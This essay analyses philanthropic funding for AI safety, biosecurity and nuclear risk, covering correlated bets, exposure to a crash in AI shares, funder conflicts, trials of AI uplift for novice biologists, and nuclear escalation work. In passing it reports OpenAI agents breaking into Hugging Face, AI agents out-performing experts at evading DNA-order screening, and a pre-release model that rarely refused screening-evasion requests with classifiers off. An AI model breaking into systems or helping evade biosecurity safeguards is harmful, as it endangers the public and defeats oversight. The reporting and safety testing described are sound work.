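Suppose a funder backs five approaches to making advanced AI safe. Each has a 20% chance of working, and only one has to work. If the approaches are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one works is 67%. Now suppose all five need the same assumption, which has a 40% chance of being true, and each then works half the time. Each approach still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one works is only

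0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 39%

Adding more approaches that need the same assumption barely helps, because the total chance of success can never exceed 40%. A sixth would add 0.6 percentage points, compared with 6.6 if all six were independent. An approach that didn't need the assumption would add as much with only a 1% chance of working.

| What the five approaches need | Chance that at least one works |
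|---|---|
| Nothing in common | 67% |
| Three need one assumption and two need another, and the two assumptions can't both be true | 65% |
| Three need one assumption and two need another, and the two assumptions are independent | 54% |
| All five need the same assumption | 39% |

Each assumption in the table has a 40% chance of being true. A funder doesn't have to be risk-averse to prefer the first row to the last, because variety raises the chance of success.

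The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1961 that developers who can't tell in advance which design will work may do better to start several in parallel, learn from the cheap early stages, and drop the weaker ones. Trying approaches one at a time usually costs less. In the independent example, a funder who stopped at the first success would pay for 3.4 approaches on average instead of five. But if each took two years, the search could last a decade, which is too slow for anyone who expects transformative AI within five years.

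A funder can also learn from early failures about the approaches it hasn't tried. If all five approaches depend on the same assumption and the first two fail, the chance that the assumption is true falls from 40% to 14%, and the third approach's chance of working falls from 20% to 7%. The funder should then look for an approach that doesn't depend on that assumption.

Some AI safety agendas share assumptions. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research gives two motivations: finding safety techniques for near-human AI agents built on large language models, and techniques that could still work for a superintelligence. Work with the first aim mostly assumes that the systems that matter will resemble today's. For example, reading a model's written reasoning for signs of deception and training a second model to do the reading would both fail if developers built AI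 that didn't reason in words.

In *my grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, one grantmaker looks for technical work ambitious enough that it might apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. The grantmaker thinks that, with alignment theory anywhere near its current level, an unaligned superintelligence would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe. Funding such work concentrates this grantmaker's bets, but it diversifies the field if most other money goes to work on systems like today's.

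Political plans differ in their assumptions too. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades, with a plan for a world where the race continues. The pause needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to verify a treaty. The other plan needs companies that care about alignment to be a few months ahead, and to spend that lead on safety research just before they release a superintelligence.

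A funder could back both plans, much as in the second row of the table. But Alexander warns that some campaigns for a pause damage the backup. If safety-minded companies stop on their own and their safety-minded employees resign, less careful companies may take the lead, while the chance of a global pause hardly changes. A funder should check whether one grant makes the other less likely to succeed before counting the two as a hedge.

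Adding unusual approaches can also take researchers from better projects. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) complains that jobs and funding in AI safety favour unambitious research, and praises people who took risks on ambitious ideas that didn't work out. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its inner workings, was probably bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have done instead. An unusual approach needs some chance of success to be worth adding, though in the example above a small one is enough.

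Independence between bets helps only when one bet's success can make up for another's failure. If two approaches must both work and each has a 20% chance, the chance of success is 4% when they are independent and 10% when they share the assumption. AI safety and biosecurity are closer to the case where both must work, because humanity has to survive both dangers and a good vaccine can't replace a failed alignment method. Shared assumptions are therefore a reason to vary the bets within AI safety, but little reason to move money from AI safety to biosecurity.

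### Money that rises and falls with AI companies

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED. Its co-founders have promised to give away most of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, valued the company's pledge at $100 billion if Anthropic reached $2 trillion, while Pillai, in *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy*, valued it at $48 billion.

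| Value of Anthropic | Value of the 5% pledge |
|---|---|
| $2 trillion, as in Olson's example | $100 billion |
| $1.5 trillion, at the listing | $75 billion |
| $960 billion, as Pillai's figure implies | $48 billion |
| $300 billion, after an 80% fall from the listing | $15 billion |

Much of the fund's money may never reach independent safety groups. The fund will belong to Anthropic, which says it will continue to do much of its AI safety research in-house and won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company mentions AI's effects on jobs as a possible use for the fund.

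Employees' donations could fall sharply as well. Olson reports that Anthropic matched early employees' donations three to one, so if one of them gave $1 million less after a crash, charities could lose $4 million. The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October 2026. An 80% fall in the stake's value would leave $26 billion, which could reduce the foundation's funding for biosecurity as well as AI safety.

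Berger's projection of about $40 billion a year in new American giving has the same weakness. An 80% fall in AI fortunes would cut it to $7–8 billion. Berger told Smith that even the full $40 billion would be less than a tenth of American philanthropy. Berger also said Coefficient has "basically no idea" how much of Anthropic's money it might attract, because so many individuals will decide separately.

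In October 2026, Chen asked roughly five people with knowledge of AI safety funding how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One, who is generally optimistic about the companies, thought the chance was "not that low". Anthropic's Claude had given this person an estimate of 10%, and they would have guessed higher. Another suggested asking AI systems for a proper forecast, since they now forecast better than people do. These are offhand guesses from before the listing, but a rough estimate is enough for a funder to see that it should plan for a crash.

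A 10% chance of losing 80% lowers the average amount available by only 8%, but if the loss happened, most of the affected donors would have to cut their grants at the same time. A charity with three such donors would find it hard to replace any of them, even though its funding might have looked well diversified a month earlier.

Chen suspects that donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash could also reduce funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving. Another commenter said that some Anthropic employees think an AI slowdown would bring down the whole economy, but wasn't sure those employees were right. If they are, donors with ordinary share portfolios would also lose money, and only those with cash or safe bonds would have much left to give.

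The field lost a major donor in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. He had promised large sums to effective altruist causes, and some grantees lost money they were counting on. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes the movement as still reckoning with his fall while expecting tens of billions of dollars from AI. Grantees should distinguish money in the bank from a promise to sell shares later. A funder can help by paying for two or three years in advance while its shares are worth a lot.

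### Mission hedging

One of Chen's commenters wondered whether a crash might be fine, because money for AI safety would be worth much less afterwards. If AI progress stalls, self-improving AI is further away and researchers have more time. This is the reasoning behind mission hedging, the practice of holding assets that rise in value when the problem gets worse. An AI safety funder with AI shares has more money if AI advances quickly, when the funder needs it most, and less if AI stalls.

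Suppose a funder has $100 million, and each dollar in AI shares has an equal chance of becoming $1.80 in a boom or 20 cents in a crash. The shares earn nothing on average, so the only reason to buy them is to have more money when it is most useful. The value of giving grows logarithmically with the amount.

| What the funder works on | Value of the same grant in a boom and in a crash | Best share of wealth in AI shares | Money to give in a boom and in a crash |
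|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, if a crash makes the work less urgent | 3 to 1 | 62.5% | $150 million, $50 million |
| Biosecurity or nuclear risk | 1 to 1 | None | $100 million, $100 million |
| AI safety, if a crash makes regulation easier to win | 1 to 3 | None | $100 million, $100 million |

If AI shares fall, funders who hold them have less money for biosecurity and nuclear risk, but pandemics and nuclear war remain just as likely. If biosecurity received $300 million a year, $240 million of it from AI fortunes, and those donors cut their giving by 80%, the field would have $108 million. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would then do 2.8 times as much good as before the cut. A foundation that had kept its biosecurity money in cash could fund the best groups that had lost support. Funders with AI shares should therefore sell enough to cover their future biosecurity and nuclear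 grants, even if they keep the shares meant for AI safety.

It is less clear whether AI safety funders should keep their AI shares. *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a crash would be a rare chance to restrict AI companies, because executives would be short of money and distracted, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the waste. It also argues that safety groups are poorly placed to use that chance because many of their leading people work inside institutions on the assumption that AI will soon be generally useful. If this is right, money for advocacy would be worth more after a crash, and AI shares would be the wrong thing to hold. A funder that pays for both alignment research and political campaigns could reasonably hold AI shares for the research and cash for the campaigns.

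AI shares can also fall while AI keeps advancing. In reply to the idea that a crash would delay self-improving AI, Chen suggested that a government might shut down Anthropic in favour of a rival's chatbot. Price competition could also hurt profits without slowing research. Shares in one company are therefore a poor hedge against progress in AI as a whole. Even a good hedge may pay out too late, because a funder that becomes rich during a very fast boom may have only months to find people to fund.

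The best holding for one funder also depends on what the others hold. A funder with $100 million would want 62.5% of it in AI shares if it were the only funder. But if other AI safety funders have another $900 million, all in AI shares, it should hold only cash. Even then, the field as a whole would have 90% of its wealth in AI shares, well above the best proportion of 62.5%.

Small donors sometimes think they can afford risky investments because they supply only a little of a cause's money. *Against much financial risk tolerance* argues that this works only if other donors' investments rise and fall at different times from their own, which is rarely completely true. The post adds that if some donors already own risky startups, the rest may have to invest very cautiously to give the group a sensible mix. It also says that mission hedging could favour either more risk or less.

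A commenter on the post objected that charitable needs have little to do with stock markets, so donors should accept more risk than ordinary investors. People saving for retirement suffer if shares fall just as they lose their jobs, but the need for earthquake relief doesn't rise when markets fall. The objection has some force for causes with many unrelated funders, but it is much weaker for AI safety and biosecurity if Chen is right that the main donors own similar assets. The commenter also pointed out that bonds aren't always safe, since the US government bond market lost about 13% in 2022.

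### Funders with similar judgement

Donors with separate fortunes can still make the same mistakes. Hazell expects the few dozen AI safety grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion a year soon, and the largest group of them works for Coefficient Giving. If Coefficient decided against funding a line of research, most of the groups doing it would have few other funders to turn to.

Suppose each of five funders has a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project. If they judge independently, all five will reject it only 1% of the time. If they all follow one adviser with the same error rate, they will all reject it 40% of the time. But independent judgement increases the risk of funding a harmful project, such as one that would publish instructions for making a virus more contagious. If each funder has a 10% chance of approving it by mistake, the chance that at least one of five independent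 funders does so is 41%, compared with 10% if they share an adviser. Biosecurity funders therefore have more reason to consult each other on dangerous research, while independent judgement is most useful where a bad grant only wastes money.

New donors may rely on an existing funder's judgement. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that Coefficient Giving offers free advice to anyone who wants to donate a significant amount, and that outside donors gave more than $300 million in about two years, mostly to global health causes it recommended. If the same thing happens in AI safety, grantees will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna's money but no less on Coefficient's judgement.

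Lightcone Commons tries to avoid this by letting each funder choose whose evaluations to rely on, which could bring in evaluators whom Coefficient would never ask. But if most funders choose the same few evaluators, the same problem will arise. Funders on the platform also commit nothing in advance, so they could all leave at once in a crash.

Donors in the same circle can share a belief without noticing it. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* questions its peers' prevailing view that Silicon Valley is especially good at turning its wealth into benefits for the world. It describes the industry's record with windfalls as mixed, and asks whether everyone is too preoccupied with finding talented people to run things. Coefficient's strategy depends heavily on finding such people. If that reliance is a mistake, a second foundation that hires similar staff from the same companies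 will probably make it too.

Political hostility toward a funder can also extend to its grantees. Olson reports that the Trump White House has sharply criticised effective altruism, including its interest in animal welfare and its comparisons of the value of different lives. A biosecurity group that needs federal officials to adopt its standards could lose their cooperation because of who funds it, even if its work involves neither subject.

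### Funders who profit from AI

Donors with AI shares may also find it harder to judge AI companies fairly. Tallinn and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic early, and Coefficient hopes to advise the company's newly rich employees. An investor could lose money if a campaign for strict regulation succeeded, and an adviser could lose future clients if it funded research that embarrassed Anthropic. Mission hedging makes this conflict unavoidable, since the hedge pays best when AI companies are growing fastest.

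Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. TNW raises the narrower problem that funding for independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. A crash in AI company valuations could cut such investigators' budgets just as the companies were trying to save money on their own safety teams.

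Berger told Smith that his organisation, Coefficient, is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake as others in the dispute between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also says that groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, that government safety institutes have struggled to keep staff, and that the public shouldn't want companies to regulate themselves. These are good reasons to prefer philanthropic scrutiny to none, but they don't show that Coefficient would be as quick to fund an investigation of Anthropic as one of OpenAI. Outsiders can't easily check, because funders rarely publish the proposals they turn down.

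Investors can also argue that prominent AI founders can raise money from many people, so a donor who refuses to invest may give up the profit without slowing AI development. This defence was weaker for the first investors in a new company than it is for someone who buys shares on the stock market, where the money goes to the previous owner. Even if investing doesn't speed up AI, owning shares may still impair a donor's judgement.

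A funder can reduce the conflict by selling its shares, or by giving a fixed sum to an independent board that decides which companies to investigate. A foundation whose wealth comes from something like farmland or insurance doesn't face the conflict. Its money may therefore do unusual good in AI safety, where it could pay for criticism of AI companies that other funders have reasons not to support, and in biosecurity and nuclear risk, where it could keep groups going through a crash.

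## Biosecurity funding and what AI changes

Governments spend billions on health security, most of it on ordinary outbreaks. If all of that money counts, biosecurity is much less neglected than AI safety. But a funder worried about global catastrophes needs to know how much goes to preventing or surviving the worst engineered pandemics, and that figure is much harder to find.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, argues that the worst threats get far too small a share of funding, because a few extreme pandemics do more harm than many smaller ones combined. Suppose a pandemic that kills 5 million people comes every 25 years on average, and there is a 0.1% chance each year of an engineered one that kills 800 million. The first causes an average of 200,000 deaths a year and the second 800,000, so a health ministry that plans only for the kind of pandemic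 it has already seen will miss four-fifths of the expected deaths.

The British government now funds biosecurity work, so the claim a former senior American policymaker made to Founders Pledge, that "without philanthropists funding work in this area, it's not going to get funded", is too strong for Britain today. In 2025 the government announced £1 billion for a group of national centres that, according to its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, will protect the country against deliberate, accidental and natural outbreaks. In 2026 UK Defence Innovation offered up to £2 million for new ways to detect, prevent and respond to biological risks (UKDI, *Defending against biological threats*), and in October the government added £100 million for an AI biosecurity laboratory.

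None of these totals separate out spending on engineered pandemics. Even a tenth of the £1 billion going to them would be about as much as Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder, gave to all of biosecurity in roughly the first eight months of 2026. These increases also come from one country, and other governments may not be doing the same. Biosecurity is clearly neglected compared with AI safety if only philanthropy counts, and probably neglected relative to the harm the worst pandemics could do.

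### How the main defences work

| Defence | How it works | Use against a natural pandemic | Use against an engineered one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air | Filters, ultraviolet light or disinfectant vapours remove or disable airborne germs | Yes, if it spreads through the air | The same |
| Respirators | The wearer breathes through a filter | Yes, if it spreads through the air | The same |
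| Sequencing-based detection | Laboratories read all the genetic material in a sample | Yes | Yes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Sellers check what a customer is ordering and who they are | No | Makes it harder to create |
| Safeguards on AI | Developers block dangerous requests or limit access | No | Hinders attackers who need AI |

Cleaner air protects everyone in a building, including people who do nothing to protect themselves. Reusable respirators last much longer than disposable masks, so a stockpile of them takes longer to run out in a long emergency.

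Detecting an outbreak early leaves more time to respond. According to Blueprint Biosecurity's *Pathogen-Agnostic Biothreat Detection*, a call for proposals from a nonprofit that works on pandemic defences, most surveillance depends on doctors recognising symptoms or on tests for known pathogens. An engineered virus might evade both. If infections double every three days, finding the outbreak nine days sooner means finding it when an eighth as many people have been infected. The extra time is useful only if a government acts on the warning and has the means to respond.

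DNA screening depends on how many sellers take part, because a buyer refused by one company can try another. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) describes gaps in this screening and in American federal rules for risky research. AI may also make screening harder. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that AI agents did better than the median human expert on a test of evading screening.

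AI safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate classifiers that block them, but both can fail. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of OpenAI's model that rarely refused requests related to evading DNA screening when its classifiers were off. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

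AI tools trained on biological data, such as DNA and protein sequences, also need their own safeguards. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, cites a risk index for such tools from two research organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND. The index covers what each tool can do, how people could misuse it, how easily they can get it and how mature the technology is.

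Vaccines and treatments are harder to classify. Founders Pledge recommends platforms that manufacturers can quickly adapt to a new disease, but is very uncertain whether these platforms would work against the worst threats.

Defences that work against both natural and engineered pandemics have an advantage for funders who care about all pandemics. If engineered pandemics cause half of all expected pandemic deaths, a screening programme that works only against them has to prevent 2% of the deaths they cause to do as much good as respirators that prevent 1% of all pandemic deaths. This advantage mostly disappears for a funder who cares only about extinction and thinks a natural pandemic almost certainly couldn't cause it.

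### Trials of AI assistance

In the largest laboratory trial, the 2025 Active Site study, AI made no detectable difference to how many novices finished the core tasks (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The researchers gave participants 39 four-hour sessions and randomly assigned about half of them to use AI models as well as the internet. Only nine people finished the core tasks, four of them with AI.

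So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The clearest sign that AI helped, though only one comparison among many, is that among those who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group completed one of the basic tasks, compared with 63% of the other group.

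On the one task where enough people succeeded to check, those who used the AI models most did no better than those who used them least. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. This could mean that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue against relying on that in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience among themselves and their SecureBio colleagues, they say the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

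A later analysis of the same trial supports them to some extent. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on a planning step that needed no manual skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as getting past this step, but only 29 of them had used a plan that could work. The others had often gone wrong because the models gave them bad advice. Twelve people went on to succeed, so the success rate in the hands-on work was as high as 41%, about twice the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may have been more able than the others, in which case 41% is too high for novices in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could well find a larger effect.

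AI helps far more when the work is entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, so this doesn't show that the novices became as capable as experts. AI models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

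Developers run trials too, but usually smaller ones. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial comparing the company's new model with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Novices used one of the two models to write a plan, and experts scored it. The trial involved no laboratory work and was too small for a statistically significant result. The choice of comparison also matters, because releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable one is already available, even when both would help an attacker much more than a search engine would.

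### Developers' own risk assessments

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model crosses the lower one if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed for a new weapon. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had crossed only the lower threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It later placed Mythos 5.1 between the two thresholds, again with some uncertainty (Anthropic).

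These judgements sound more alarming than the laboratory trial's results, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because the trial tested older models on people with almost no training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. Gounder reports that the five worrying cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists.

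But the evidence behind the judgements is thin. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and noted that the tests with human participants may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Developers also have a commercial interest in the answer. Independent testers help with this conflict of interest, and one of them, SecureBio, found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology but saw no sudden jump over earlier models. SecureBio had only 18 days from first access to final report, too short for an eight-week laboratory trial.

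### What nobody has measured yet

The biggest gap is how well test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory. Stephen Turner's team at the University of Virginia, which has the $3.4 million Hewlett grant, plans to recruit about 150 students in biology and related fields and randomly assign them to use either a leading AI model or web search to write or correct laboratory protocols. The company Signature Science will then score the protocols and test them on harmless organisms, without knowing which group wrote them (UVA School of Data Science). This should show whether AI-assisted protocols work when professionals carry them out, but not whether the students could carry them out themselves.

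Trials of experts are even scarcer, although experts may be the first people AI makes dangerous. A co-author of the Active Site trial, writing for METR (2026), expects such studies to be substantially harder because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for original research. Existing trials also don't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that the laboratory workflow in OpenAI's November 2026 tests was simulated.

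Staff time, rather than money, limits this research. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million but took four people more than a year. The METR post recommends running trials about twice a year, which at the same price would cost $3.8 million a year, about 2.5% of what Coefficient had given to biosecurity by September 2026. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place.

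Better trials might change a biosecurity budget less than one would expect. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters thought the chance of a human-caused outbreak would then be twice as high. If human-caused outbreaks account for half of the harm that respirators could prevent, a stockpile of respirators would be worth 1.5 times as much as before. This would change the decision to buy only if the stockpile had already been worth at least two-thirds of its cost, but less than its full cost. The result would matter more for AI safeguards, because their value depends almost entirely on how much AI helps attackers.

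### Coefficient Giving's 2026 call for proposals

In spring 2026, Coefficient Giving invited anyone with a biosecurity project to apply in 500 words or fewer by 11 May. It expected its biosecurity team to give more than $100 million that year through this call and other grants, and the team had passed that total by September (Coefficient Giving).

The call had four priorities: stopping germs from spreading, through air cleaning and protective equipment; safeguards and rules for risky technology; policy work; and bringing more people into the field. Coefficient Giving's suggested projects ranged from testing whether household fabrics could replace the filters in a home-made air cleaner to campaigning for governments to stockpile reusable respirators. It had previously funded ProEquip, which works on stockpiles for critical infrastructure workers.

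For work on AI and biology, it mainly wanted tests credible enough that a bad result would clearly call for action, and safeguards that stay effective as AI gets better at coding. It also wanted to know how quickly downloadable models are catching up in dangerous abilities.

Coefficient left several of the best-known defences out of its core priorities. It said it was much less likely to fund sequencing-based detection, rapid diagnostics, germicidal ultraviolet light, adaptable vaccines and treatments, or protection for crops. Founders Pledge lists sequencing, germicidal light and adaptable medical platforms among its promising opportunities, so the two organisations disagree about priorities, or at least about which gaps are left for philanthropy. A donor who agrees with Founders Pledge may find good projects in these areas that Coefficient, the largest funder, has passed over.

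### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced its laboratory on 24 October 2026 with funding of "up to £300mn", only a third of which is government money. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives the rest as follows.

| Contributor | Contribution | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| British government | Funding | £100 million |
| OpenAI | Computing and model credits, and access to its most capable relevant models | £100 million |
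| Anthropic | Model credits, model access and technical support | Up to £100 million |
| Google DeepMind | Research collaboration and possible access to its models | None given |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biological AI models, and expertise | None given |

The laboratory can't pay a virologist or buy a sequencing machine with model credits. If it needs only £30 million worth of AI, the remaining £170 million in company support adds nothing to its work. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they give the laboratory a reason to build its systems around two companies' models. But if its research needs a lot of computing, the credits free the government's money for people and equipment.

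The £100 million is also hard to judge, because the government didn't say how many years it covers. It would be £25 million a year over four years, but only £10 million a year over ten. Stan also noted that the announcement named no director, site or start date. The money is part of a package of more than £600 million for AI security, which includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models.

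The laboratory's first two tasks are to detect new threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. Both would help against natural outbreaks and are outside Coefficient's core priorities. The Cabinet Office also wants philanthropic money, so foundations may soon have to decide whether to contribute. It would help them to ask first what the laboratory can't do with its existing funding, since a gift that replaces later government funding would add little.

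### Whether AI is widening the field or narrowing it

So far, AI money seems to be expanding biosecurity more than narrowing it. Coefficient gives AI as one of its main reasons for spending more, but its first priority is equipment that protects people from any airborne germ. The British laboratory has "AI" in its name because it will use AI, and its remit covers a wide range of biological threats. The OpenAI Foundation also says it will favour defences that work against any pathogen.

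Biosecurity funding has grown, but its focus has narrowed somewhat. Tests of AI models and safeguards against their misuse do nothing about natural pandemics, and Coefficient hasn't published how much of its biosecurity money goes to them. If AI-specific work took 10% of $65 million in 2025 and 50% of $150 million in 2026, funding for everything else still rose from $58.5 million to $75 million. The real shares could be quite different, but if the 2025 share was 10%, AI-specific work would have to take more than 60% of the 2026 total before funding for other work fell. A rapid-diagnostics group could still lose funding, because rapid diagnostics are now a low priority for the largest funder.

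Whether the field could absorb far more money depends on how it is spent. Biosecurity, like AI safety, is limited by a shortage of people, and Coefficient says people with exciting biosecurity proposals are often too slow to ask for funding. If research and policy groups suddenly received an extra $500 million, they would probably need a long time to hire the staff to use it.

By contrast, a fairly small team could spend a large sum on equipment. If a reusable respirator with spare filters cost $50, supplying 10 million essential workers would take $500 million. But governments might have bought the respirators anyway, or could be persuaded to. A $5 million campaign with a 10% chance of winning a $500 million public stockpile buys $50 million worth of respirators on average, ten times what the same money would buy directly. Founders Pledge generally favours advocacy for this reason, except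 where governments are unlikely to share the funder's aims. A large new biosecurity funder could therefore start with campaigns for public stockpiles and keep enough money in reserve to buy the equipment itself if the campaigns fail.

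## Nuclear risk funding and what AI changes

Nuclear risk gets much less philanthropic money than biosecurity. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts the total at about $45 million a year worldwide, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone had given to biosecurity by September 2026. Less than half of the $45 million pays for the work most relevant to preventing a catastrophe. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 with no successor under negotiation, and China is building about 100 warheads a year.

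### What happened when MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation, one of the field's largest funders since the 1980s, announced in 2021 that it would leave. Estimates of its share of the field's funding range from about a third to 54%. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, used data from a network of peace and security funders to estimate that MacArthur gave $15 million of the $47 million granted in an average year from 2014 to 2020. Longview Philanthropy cited two higher shares, 54% of $51.9 million in 2018 and 45% of an $81 million field. Foundations often award several years' money at once, which may explain the high figure for 2018. MacArthur's own total of $100 million for 2015 to 2020 comes to about $17 million a year, close to Toma's estimate.

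MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* gives the foundation's reasons for winding down its nuclear programme. The programme was a time-limited "Big Bet" on eliminating stockpiles of material that countries could use in weapons. An outside evaluation in 2020 found that grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk, but saw no "line-of-sight" to the programme's goals, which included an international agreement on weapons material by 2030. In *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Inside Philanthropy that people had worked on this problem since the 1960s and that it can be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five to ten years. The evaluation is therefore better evidence that MacArthur's goal was too ambitious than that nuclear grants don't work.

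MacArthur left more carefully than many funders do. It gave grantees about three years' notice and roughly $30 million in final grants, including $12.8 million in flexible support for ten core organisations. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reports that nearly half of the ten found some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their work. A few grantees in another part of the programme said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of money. Losing them could do lasting damage to a field that has had the same leaders for decades.

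Toma had predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". The evaluation rests on 62 interviews and doesn't count how many experts left, so it can't confirm that. Some established groups coped well. John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation was very stable and would adjust. Groups with few other large donors were in more danger. AI safety depends on Coefficient even more than nuclear work depended on MacArthur, and if a crash in AI shares cut Coefficient's funding, grantees wouldn't get the three years' notice that MacArthur gave.

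### Who replaced the money

Carnegie Corporation of New York is now the largest private funder of nuclear security. In *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), it announced a joint fund of up to $10.2 million with Founders Pledge, Longview, the peacebuilding organisation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call and awarded $5.44 million to 12 projects (Carnegie's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026)). On the day of that announcement, Carnegie also announced *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). About $3 million of Carnegie's money appears in both announcements, so the combined total is roughly $10.7 million.

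These funders seem to have replaced most of the dollars. In 2023 Founders Pledge put the field's remaining funding at about $30 million a year, roughly the old total minus MacArthur's $15 million. Counting the $10 million a year that Longview Philanthropy planned to give, Toma expected about $42 million, which is close to Longview's current estimate for the whole field. But inflation has reduced what the money buys, and Longview says that nobody fully replaced MacArthur.

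The new money also comes with more conditions. MacArthur gave large, flexible grants that organisations could spend on rent or salaries. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) offers $50,000 to $1 million for specific projects, limits overheads to 15%, and asks applicants to show how their work would lower nuclear risk. A research centre could win one of these grants and still struggle to keep its senior staff between projects.

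### Limiting a war after it starts

Founders Pledge, in *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom*, argues that donors should pay more attention to what happens after someone uses a nuclear weapon. This "right of boom" work includes planning how to stop a limited nuclear war from escalating, keeping hotlines working during one, and feeding the survivors. Most nuclear philanthropy pays for prevention, such as arms control and stopping more countries from getting the bomb.

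The argument starts from how much worse large wars are than small ones. The Hiroshima bomb killed about 70,000 to 140,000 people. One study cited by Founders Pledge estimates that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 bombs of that size would kill 27 million people directly. Over 250 million more could starve in the nuclear winter that followed. A hundred times as many bombs would therefore kill about 2,000 times as many people, even using the higher figure for Hiroshima. Other researchers dispute the cooling, but even half that famine toll would exceed 100 million. Ending such a war after the first bomb would prevent almost all the deaths.

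Founders Pledge estimated how much money right-of-boom work gets by reading the descriptions of nuclear grants in a database of peace and security funding. Even counting doubtful cases, the work got at most a thirtieth of the total. The grants listed add up to about $16.7 million over several years, two-thirds of it from Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy for research on nuclear winter and emergency food. Very little went to research on stopping escalation.

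That estimate dates from early 2023, and funders have since moved towards this work. In its first round, the consortium gave about $1.8 million, a third of the money, to three projects: one testing how limited nuclear strikes affect escalation, one on restoring deterrence after it fails, and one modelling the effects of nuclear war. Founders Pledge also funded research in 2025 on how to end a nuclear war. The field may therefore now spend more than a thirtieth of its money this way.

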